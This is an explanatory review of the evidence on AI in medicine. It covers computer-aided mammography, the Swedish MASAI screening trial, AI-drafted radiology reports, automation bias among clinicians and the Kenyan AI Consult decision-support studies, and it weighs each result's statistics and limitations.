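At the seven facilities, recalls rose by nearly a third and biopsies by a fifth, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram after the facilities began using CAD. The researchers estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer detected.

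In the later study, CAD no longer increased recalls, but it still brought no benefit. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD, to allow for learning, did not change the result. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was lower with CAD (83.3%, against 89.6% without). Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD on the harder cases. Neither study was randomized, so unmeasured differences between the groups could have hidden a small benefit, but they are unlikely to have hidden a gain as large as the one reported at approval.

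### Why the test gain disappeared

One likely cause is the number of false marks. Lehman and colleagues considered the most optimistic case, in which CAD raises sensitivity by 20% and so finds one more cancer per 1,000 women. To find that cancer, a radiologist would have to pick out the one useful mark and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. A radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of false marks in a row may well dismiss the true one too.

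CAD was also better at finding some signs, such as calcifications, than others. These small calcium deposits often accompany ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk duct. Both studies found more of these cancers with CAD, but no increase in invasive ones. Ductal carcinoma in situ usually grows more slowly, and some cases would never cause harm, so finding more of it may save few lives.

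CAD may also have changed how radiologists read mammograms. In the intended workflow, it could only add a second look. But Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study in which radiologists were less likely to report a visible lesion if CAD had not marked it, which is a form of automation bias. They also cite a reader study that found the marks had no effect on radiologists. The evidence that CAD made radiologists miss cancers is therefore weaker than the evidence that it failed to help.

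The effect also depends on what the software replaces. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomized trial involving 31,057 women, compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it and found very similar detection rates. This does not conflict with the American results, since the trial did not test whether CAD improved a single reader's performance.

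### How the Swedish trial used AI

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, so software that safely removed some second readings would save a lot of work. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this at four sites in southwest Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reports how many cancers screening found in each group.

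Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. It assigned each woman after her mammogram, so neither she nor the staff taking the images knew which group she would join. The radiologists did know which group's images they were reading, and they rolled a die before each session to choose the group.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. It was set to give each score to about a tenth of examinations.

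- One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9.
- Two radiologists read examinations with a score of 10.
- For the riskiest 1%, the instructions were to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. As with the 1998 product, radiologists were to read the images before turning on the marks, but they could see the risk score from the start.

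| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalls with cancer | 30% | 26% |

Screening in the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The 76 extra cancers came with only 7 extra false recalls, a very different trade-off from the one at the seven American facilities. The workload figure counts readings, not hours, so it does not show how much time the radiologists saved.

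Test readings would not have predicted this difference between the two generations. A breast-imaging guide in the *ESR Essentials* series describes a reader study of a modern program in which sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. This gain in sensitivity is smaller than the one the FDA cited in 1998.

### Why interval cancers say more than detection counts

When screening detects more cancers, some of the extra ones would have caused symptoms within months, and finding those early may help. Others would have caused no symptoms before the next screening, which would have found them anyway. Some would never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which exposes women to unnecessary treatment.

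MASAI's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Finding harmless tumours cannot lower this rate, which falls only if screening catches cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed in that period.

Even perfect reading would not prevent every interval cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31% of cases. The other cancers may have grown after the screening or may have been invisible to a human reader.

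*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 cases) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard group (about 93 cases).

### The non-inferiority margin

The trial was designed to show that AI does not raise the rate of interval cancers too much, rather than that AI lowers it. AI would save so many readings that it would be worth having even if it only matched double reading. No trial can prove that two rates are exactly equal, so the researchers chose in advance the largest increase they would accept, called the non-inferiority margin, and set it at 20%. At the standard group's rate, that allows about 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, or one more per 2,800.

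The AI method passes the test if the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates lies entirely below 1.20. This interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The table compares the trial's result with two invented ones.

| Ratio of interval cancer rates (95% confidence interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18), the trial's result | Non-inferior, but not shown to be better |
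| 0.75 (0.60 to 0.94), invented | Better, because the whole range is below 1 |
| 0.95 (0.71 to 1.27), invented | Undecided, because the range extends past 1.20 |

The trial narrowly met its target. Two more interval cancers in the AI group, 84 instead of 82, would have raised the upper end of the range to about 1.21, and the trial would have missed it. The data fit anything from a reduction of a third to an increase of 18%. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) introduced the result as a 12% reduction. That is the best single estimate, but the trial did not establish any reduction.

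Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, a statistically significant difference, while specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises with the detection count. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the standard group, its sensitivity would still have been 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78.4%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the extra detections, and would have appeared even if all of those tumours had been harmless.

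### Objections and replies

Overdiagnosis is the hardest objection to settle. Counting both screening and interval cases, the AI group had about 420 cancers and the standard group about 355, although randomization should have put similar numbers of women with tumours in each group. Some of the 65 extra cases may be due to chance. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have been found later or not at all.

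The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers that screening found, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, about half of them high-grade, with no increase in the lowest grade. A position paper from an expert panel, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, interprets this pattern as a sign of real benefit. The interval cancers fit this interpretation, since the AI group had fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), although Gommers and colleagues present these counts only descriptively. Later screening rounds would provide better evidence, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if AI mainly brought diagnoses forward. The trial has not shown an effect on deaths.

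The setting was also narrow, since all four sites used the same make of mammography machine and the same AI program. In January 2026, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* described MASAI as the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. The European panel cites two non-randomized studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%, so the increase is probably not limited to Sweden. The saving in work depends on local practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that Germany's programme also requires two readers, but a clinic that uses one has no second reading to drop.

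Results for one version of a program may not hold for the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so the update brought no improvement.

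Of the 16 radiologists, 11 read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year and 14 had over five years of practice. The same radiologists read for both groups, so their skill cannot explain the difference between the groups. But the trial does not show how well a novice would do as the only reader of an examination that the AI had scored as low risk. It also tested scores, marks, single reading and the instruction on the riskiest 1% together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

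### What a report-writing model could copy

Developers of a model that drafts radiology reports could copy much of MASAI's design. A hospital's image system could randomly assign examinations to AI drafting or normal practice. The researchers could set an acceptable margin before they started, count every reading and follow patients through registries. They would have to keep the model unchanged, or at least record each change. The first woman enrolled in MASAI in 2021, and the trial's main result appeared in 2026. Few developers of general models would keep a product unchanged for that long.

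Other features of MASAI depend on looking for a single disease. Tissue samples and a cancer registry firmly established who had breast cancer. A chest X-ray report may cover a dozen findings, and for many of them the only reference is another radiologist's report, which may also omit something. Screening programs also invite healthy women back at fixed intervals, so missed cancers can be counted. A finding missed in a hospital patient's report may be discovered a week later, at another hospital, or not at all.

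The number of patients needed is another obstacle. MASAI needed about 106,000 women to collect about 175 interval cancers, and it only just met its margin. For a disease whose missed cases come to light a tenth as often, an equally precise trial would need about a million patients. The same problem would arise separately for each rare disease that a report-writing model might miss.

The order of work in MASAI is also hard to copy with drafted reports. Radiologists in the trial could examine the images before they turned on the software's marks. A drafted report saves the most time if the radiologist starts from it, and reading the images unaided first reduces that saving somewhat.

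Developers could avoid some of these problems by choosing one important finding, such as lung cancer on chest X-rays, and counting the cases diagnosed after a report that did not mention it. Such a trial could be as rigorous as MASAI, but it would not test the accuracy of the rest of the report.

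## Radiology reports drafted by AI and checked by radiologists

Several companies have built vision-language models that read an X-ray or CT scan and draft the report a radiologist would normally dictate. The radiologist compares the draft with the images, edits it and signs it. The safety of this arrangement depends on how accurate the drafts are and how reliably radiologists correct the errors.

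### Where an error can enter and who might catch it

The model drafts the report from the images, sometimes along with other records. According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), Harrison.ai's software also uses earlier scans, the patient's history and earlier reports. The draft can contain errors if the hospital's system attaches the wrong earlier scan. The system may also fail to send an image, and Asadi and colleagues found that some models will describe one anyway.

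An AI-drafted report may describe a finding that is not on the image, put a real one on the wrong side, or be wrong about its size or whether it has grown. The radiologist can check each of these statements against the image. An omission is harder to catch because there is no statement to check, so the radiologist has to find the abnormality unaided while reading a fluent report that does not mention it.

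After the radiologist signs the report, the doctor who ordered the scan usually acts on the text. A mistake may be discovered when a colleague reviews the report, when the patient has another scan, or when the patient gets worse. A model that uses earlier reports may also copy the mistake into the next draft, where it will look like a finding confirmed by a second report.

### Breakthrough designation and clearance

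As of June 2026, the FDA had not authorised any product that drafts reports from images, according to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026). Companies cannot sell such a product in the United States without authorisation, but radiology practices were already using several on patients' scans in research studies that ethics boards had approved.

Three of the companies have received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation, which gives a company more regular contact with the agency, flexibility in trial design where appropriate, and priority review. The designation does not mean that the FDA has found the product safe or effective, and the agency does not usually explain why a product qualified. According to Harrison.ai's announcement, only 16% of designated devices have ever received marketing authorisation.

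| Product | What it produces | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita CXR | Draft findings for chest X-rays | Designation, March 2026 |
| Aidoc First Read | Draft report text for chest X-rays | Designation, June 2026 |
| Harrison.ai draft reporting | Draft reports | Designation, November 2026 |
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Marks on the image for four categories of finding | Clearance, September 2026 |

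Mosaic Clinical Technologies, which announced the Cognita designation, is a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, a large American radiology practice. Aidoc and Harrison.ai still described their drafting products as investigational at the end of November.

A designation can also cover less than the whole product. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, describes a feature that would draft text for more than 100 findings, but Palmer reports that the designation applies to its use in detecting and describing four life-threatening findings.

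DeepHealth's product did get clearance, and it too is built on a foundation model, a large model that developers train broadly and then adapt to particular tasks. But it does not write reports. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes software that detects and locates nodules, consolidation, abnormalities around the centre of the chest, and abnormalities of the space around the lungs. An evaluator can count right and wrong marks in these four categories, much as with the older single-purpose programs.

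Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, told Palmer that testing every finding separately would be infeasible. A drafting model also gives each finding a location, a severity and often a comparison with an earlier scan, and it can get any of these wrong.

Sham Sokka of DeepHealth told Palmer that drafting models need high specificity as well as high sensitivity. If a model checked for 100 findings with 99% specificity for each, a healthy patient's draft would contain one false finding on average. If the errors were independent, only 37% of healthy patients would get a draft with no false findings, compared with about 90% at 99.9% specificity. A radiologist who has to delete false findings from most normal reports will save little time and may stop reading the drafts carefully.

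### Four ways to score a draft

The simplest automatic scores measure how many words or phrases the draft shares with the radiologist's report. Others use a program such as CheXbert to extract a list of findings from both texts and compare the lists. A third kind, which includes GREEN, asks a language model to match the findings and count the errors. GREEN's formula is:

score = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

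The table applies simplified versions of all three to invented drafts. The radiologist's report reads "Small left pleural effusion. Enlarged heart." (A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.) In the last row, the nodule is real and the radiologist missed it.

| Draft | Words of the report that it shares | Findings that match | GREEN formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Small right pleural effusion. Enlarged heart." | 5 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0.50 |
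| "Cardiomegaly, with a little fluid around the left lung." | 1 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| "Enlarged heart." | 2 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| "Small left pleural effusion. Enlarged heart. Nodule in the right lung." | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2, and 1 extra | 0.67 |

Word overlap gives a high score to the draft with the effusion on the wrong side and a very low score to the second draft, which is correct. Extracting findings corrects the low score but not the high one, because a label such as "pleural effusion" does not specify the side. The GREEN formula handles both drafts if the language model judges each error correctly, but it gives the same score to a wrong side and an omission, which may have very different consequences. Like any score based only on the radiologist's report, it also penalizes the last draft for including a finding the radiologist missed.

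Radiologists can avoid that last problem because they can look at the image as well as the report. They often use peer review on a scale such as RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) developed. A second radiologist rates whether they agree with the report and, if not, whether the difference is likely to matter clinically. This is slow and expensive, and two radiologists can overlook the same thing. Reviewers also differ in their ratings. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that many of the judgements are subjective. Hong thinks the models are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, and that they still invent some.

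### Flamingo-CXR: preferred reports that contained errors

An early expert evaluation shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2024) built Flamingo-CXR, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. A panel of radiologists compared its reports with clinicians' reports on the same images and, as a separate task, looked for errors in each.

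At least half of the panel rated the model's report as equivalent or preferable for 77.7% of X-rays from ordinary inpatients and outpatients. The figure was 94% for those with no important abnormality and 56.1% for X-rays from intensive care, where patients are sicker and their images more complicated.

The error counts for the same inpatient and outpatient group look quite different:

| Clinically significant errors | Share of cases |
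|---|---|
| In both reports | 24.8% |
| In the model's report only | 22.8% |
| In the clinician's report only | 14.0% |
| In neither | 38.4% |

Adding the rows shows that 47.6% of the model's reports had a clinically significant error, compared with 38.8% of the clinicians' reports. The model's error rate was about nine percentage points higher, even though the panel found its report at least as good as the clinician's in more than three-quarters of cases.

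The two results are compatible. "Equivalent or preferable" includes ties, and two reports with one serious error each may well be rated equivalent. Half the panel could also prefer a report in which the other half saw a serious problem. But a company that quoted only the 77.7% would leave out that nearly half of the drafts needed an important correction. The high human error rate also means that the reports developers use as reference answers are often wrong.

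### Drafts in clinical use

The best-documented deployment took place at Northwestern University's hospitals in Chicago between November 2023 and April 2024. The university's own engineers had built the model. They compared X-rays that radiologists reported using its drafts with a baseline set of the same types of X-ray reported without them. Morton reports in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* that documentation efficiency rose 15.5% with no loss of clinical accuracy. The average time per report fell from about 189 seconds to 160.

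The model also screened for unexpected pneumothorax. It found 72.7% of the clinically significant cases with 99.9% specificity, according to ScienceBlog. This makes it useful as an extra check, since it rarely raises false alarms. Relying on it alone would be dangerous because more than a quarter of these patients would have had no warning in their draft reports.

The Northwestern study was prospective but not randomized. Matching by type of X-ray does not guarantee that the patients were equally sick or that the same radiologists read both sets, so part of the time saving could have another cause.

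More recent figures are larger, but they come mostly from companies that make the products.

| Source | Evidence | Main result with drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern | X-rays in routine care, matched baseline | 15.5% less time, no drop in accuracy |
| Cognita | Internal validation | 18% better efficiency, more detections of some findings |
| Radiology Partners | Eight million CT and X-ray reports | Efficiency up 20% for CT and about 31% for X-ray |
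| Harrison.ai | Pilot reader study | 49% less reporting time |
| Aidoc | Blinded peer review of over 20,000 cases | Fewer clinically significant discrepancies |

AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation* gives the Cognita figures. In *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, Hall (2026) attributes the Radiology Partners figures to the radiologist Nina Kottler. If efficiency means reports per hour, a 31% increase would cut the time per report by only 24%, which is closer to the Northwestern result than 31% is.

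Aidoc's study of First Read is the most informative about errors. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) gives the preliminary results. Specialist radiologists reviewed the final reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found clinically significant discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

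That would be 20 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 CT scans and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-rays, a worthwhile improvement if the drafts caused it. Blinding keeps the reviewers from favouring one set of reports, but it does not make the two sets comparable. Without random assignment, the same difference could appear because radiologists used the drafts more often on easier scans, or because better radiologists used them more often.

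Harrison.ai reports that in an internal test covering 14 important types of finding, its drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist had missed when reading alone. This result doesn't measure how often a draft's omissions lead radiologists to miss findings they would otherwise have seen. Suppose 1,000 patients each have an important finding, and a radiologist alone would miss 40 of them. If the draft mentions 25 of those 40 and the radiologist accepts every one, 25 patients benefit. But suppose the draft also omits 100 findings that the radiologist would have seen alone. If the radiologist overlooks a quarter of those because the draft doesn't mention them, 25 other patients have their findings missed, and the total missed is still 40.

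*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes an experiment in which three radiologists reported cases from either a standard template or a draft that GPT-4 had written to imitate a real AI system. The researchers planted one to three errors in half of the cases. Average reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft, and the number of clinically significant errors did not differ significantly. This is encouraging, since the radiologists evidently corrected many of the planted errors, but with only three readers the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in errors.

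Results for other kinds of imaging AI suggest that neither speed nor accuracy will improve everywhere. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz argues that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check every mark. AuntMinnie reports that reporting time for chest CT at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands fell by 14.6% after the hospital introduced a lung nodule tool, but rose by 7.1% for emergency scans. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a prospective crossover study in which AI made readers faster but not more accurate.

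### Do radiologists notice when the AI is wrong?

Deployment studies count the errors left in final reports, but they cannot show what a radiologist would have written without the draft. Experiments that deliberately supply wrong suggestions test this more directly, though the main ones in radiology used a suggested category or brief advice rather than a whole draft.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

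| Experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists made fewer errors, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that tested only cases the software got right would not learn that its junior radiologists were more likely to be misled.

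The effect also occurs when radiologists think the advice comes from a human. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with advice written by human experts, and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but wrong advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy under either label. Saying they distrust AI therefore does little to protect radiologists from its wrong advice.

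*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted how much the assistance helped a radiologist. Whether the AI was right mattered much more. This conflicts somewhat with the mammography experiment, although that experiment measured resistance to deliberately wrong suggestions rather than the overall effect of a real system's output.

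Companies acknowledge the problem, as Aidoc did when it announced its designation (Hall, 2026, *Aidoc's First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). One possible remedy is software that flags its own unreliable readings. In a mammography study from the RSNA conference in late 2026, which Hall also covers, readers had a mean sensitivity of 95% with such a system, compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% unaided. The negative predictive value with standard AI was only 71.1%, so cancers must have been far more common in this test than in ordinary screening, where the gain may be much smaller.

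The report's layout may also matter. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* covers research on how the reporting format changes where radiologists look on a chest X-ray. It lists the timing of the AI's output and the interface design among the factors that need systematic testing.

### Doctors using language models for general diagnosis

Trials of language models on written or simulated cases can show more clearly when a model's advice helps and when it harms, because the researchers know the correct diagnosis and what the model suggested. Radiologists do not read images in these trials, so the results are evidence about how clinicians use advice rather than about drafted reports.

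*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. Participants listed up to three diagnoses, and the list included the correct one 57.5% of the time with GPT-5 and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

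The participants with GPT-5 answered each case before and after seeing its suggestion. When their first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, they corrected their answer in 85 of 178 cases and did not adopt the suggestion in the other 93. In this trial, participants missed far more diagnoses by ignoring correct suggestions than by following wrong ones.

Bentegeac and colleagues found that only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. That probably understates the risk from wrong suggestions. About a quarter of the GPT-5 group's answers were correct at the start, and 69 is about a quarter of the group's total, so the 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right and could not have misled anyone.

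Medical students were easier to mislead. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students three written cases. Students with ChatGPT-4o chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those with only websites and other conventional resources. But the students with ChatGPT-4o did worse than the others on one case, about a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that starts in childhood.

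| The misleading case, 34 students with ChatGPT-4o | Before the suggestion | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose rheumatoid arthritis (correct) | 25 | 18 |
| Chose juvenile idiopathic arthritis | 1 | 13 |

Two students who had the right answer asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease and then kept their original diagnosis, but most did not ask. Roemer and colleagues count 8 cases of over-reliance among 29 wrong suggestions, which seems low given that 12 more students ended up diagnosing the juvenile disease in this case alone. The count may include only students who had started with the right answer.

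Before the students used the model, the more confident ones were more often right. Afterwards, their confidence rose but was no longer related to their accuracy, so a supervisor could not have used it to decide which diagnoses to check.

Counting how often people agree with a wrong suggestion can exaggerate automation bias, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) addressed this problem in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, in which 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some.

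When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Most of the agreement would therefore probably have happened without the suggestion. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and the data fit anything from a slight reduction in the odds of agreeing to a fivefold increase. Overall, the doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. One of the study's listed affiliations is the assistant's maker. Doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would in an ordinary clinic.

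These trials disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Bentegeac and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than both groups. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who worked through each case with the model in a structured way scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for doctors with conventional resources and 90% for the model alone.

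Training doctors to use AI can increase its benefit but does not reliably prevent harm. Bentegeac and colleagues also report a trial in Pakistan in which doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The half who then received only correct suggestions scored 84.9%, while the half who received deliberate errors in three of their six cases scored 73.3%.

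In these trials, clinicians usually did better with a good model than without one, but less well than the model alone, and they adopted some of its mistakes. The results therefore don't show that a human check makes an AI system safe, or that it makes no difference. Checking could work less well for drafted radiology reports than it did in these trials, because a radiologist reads dozens of reports in a shift and has a strong reason to finish each one quickly. It could also work better, because a radiologist can check a statement against the image in seconds, while a doctor often cannot check a diagnosis until test results arrive.

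### The evidence that radiologists' organisations want

The ACR has long opposed relying on AI without a radiologist. In 2020, the ACR and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) told the FDA that it was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous imaging AI without more rigorous testing and surveillance. They asked for tests on data from several sites, with different patients, scanners and imaging methods. Drafting products avoid the main objection because they keep the radiologist in charge. The request for varied test data applies equally to them.

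Both organisations joined their Canadian, European, and Australian and New Zealand counterparts in a 2024 statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues). They advised buyers to evaluate a product's claims before introducing it and to keep monitoring its stability and safety in use. The ACR turned similar advice into ARCH-AI, a recognition scheme that requires radiology departments to set up a group to oversee AI, keep an inventory of their software, test each product locally and monitor its results.

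To help with monitoring, the ACR runs a registry called Assess-AI, which compares the output of AI products with radiologists' reports. This works well for a program that flags a single disease if the radiologist reaches an independent conclusion, but less well for drafts, because the radiologist's final report starts as the AI's text. Any error the radiologist misses will count as agreement, so the drafts will appear more accurate as radiologists rely on them more.

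A hospital could avoid this by having a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without seeing the draft or the signed report. It could then count the findings that both the draft and the first radiologist missed. These second readings would take up some of the time that drafting saves.

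## A decision-support trial in Kenya: better notes, no proven change in outcomes

The studies of drafted radiology reports measured reporting time and errors but did not check whether patients recovered. Researchers have checked this for AI Consult, a tool that reviews clinicians' records at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinicians used the tool in routine care, and three studies examined the safety of its advice, the quality of the clinicians' decisions and the outcomes of their patients. AI Consult reads only text, so its results don't show how well a model interprets X-rays.

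### How AI Consult works

Clinical officers see most of Penda's patients. They train for three years, complete a supervised internship, and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the tool, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4o without further training of the model. In the first, used from February 2024, the officer clicked a button to ask for feedback.

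The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically whenever the officer finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. It shows green if it detects no problem, yellow if it has advice that the officer may choose to open, and red for serious concerns. Red opens a message that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still keep the original decision.

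### Harmful and helpful advice in 1,469 records

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied the tool's first version in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Thirty Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which an officer had asked for the tool's fullest form of advice. They compared the officer's original note, the advice and the final note.

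Hallucinations, meaning invented or inaccurate content, appeared in 50 consultations (3.4%). Some were misread abbreviations, as when the model expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the officer meant "fair general condition". In another kind of error, the model treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although readings are normally lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

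Potentially harmful recommendations were more common. The reviewers found them in 115 consultations (7.8%) and rated 37 as major concerns and 78 as minor. These recommendations usually included an inappropriate medicine or omitted an important possible diagnosis. In 67 cases, the final note reflected all or part of the advice. Penda's follow-up found that none of these patients came to harm as a result.

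The tool's advice also led officers to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of the 547 original notes that the reviewers had safety concerns about. Helpful corrections therefore outnumbered harmful advice in the final notes by nearly two to one.

But Agweyu and colleagues point out that officers adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations and only 22% of the beneficial ones. (The 22% seems to divide the 118 corrections by nearly all the risky notes. Counting only the cases in which the model gave helpful guidance, the share is 118 of 480, or about 25%.)

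Officers changed nothing in response to the tool in 62% of consultations, which may partly explain why they seemed to prefer bad advice. An audit of the major concerns found that most were omissions, such as when the tool endorsed a wrong treatment already in the officer's note. An officer who does nothing counts as adopting that kind of advice, but has to rewrite the note to adopt a correction. The comparison may therefore partly measure reluctance to change a note, in addition to any automation bias.

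The counts of harmful advice are also uncertain. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, and only a tenth of the records had a second reviewer. The study had no comparison group either, so it can't show how many risky decisions the officers would have corrected by themselves.

### Fewer errors in the second version's notes

Korom and colleagues did have a comparison group. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version of the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The paper describes a quality-improvement study of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. The analysis covered 57 officers with the tool and 49 without it.

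A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, graded the notes from 5,666 of the visits. They scored four aspects of care from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover the period from 1 March. The error rates in the table are calculated from the published relative reductions and the published number of visits per error avoided.

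| Aspect of care | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The physicians who graded the visits found a treatment error in about half of those where the tool was used. When two of them graded the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than by chance (0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement like this usually makes a real difference look smaller rather than creating a false one.

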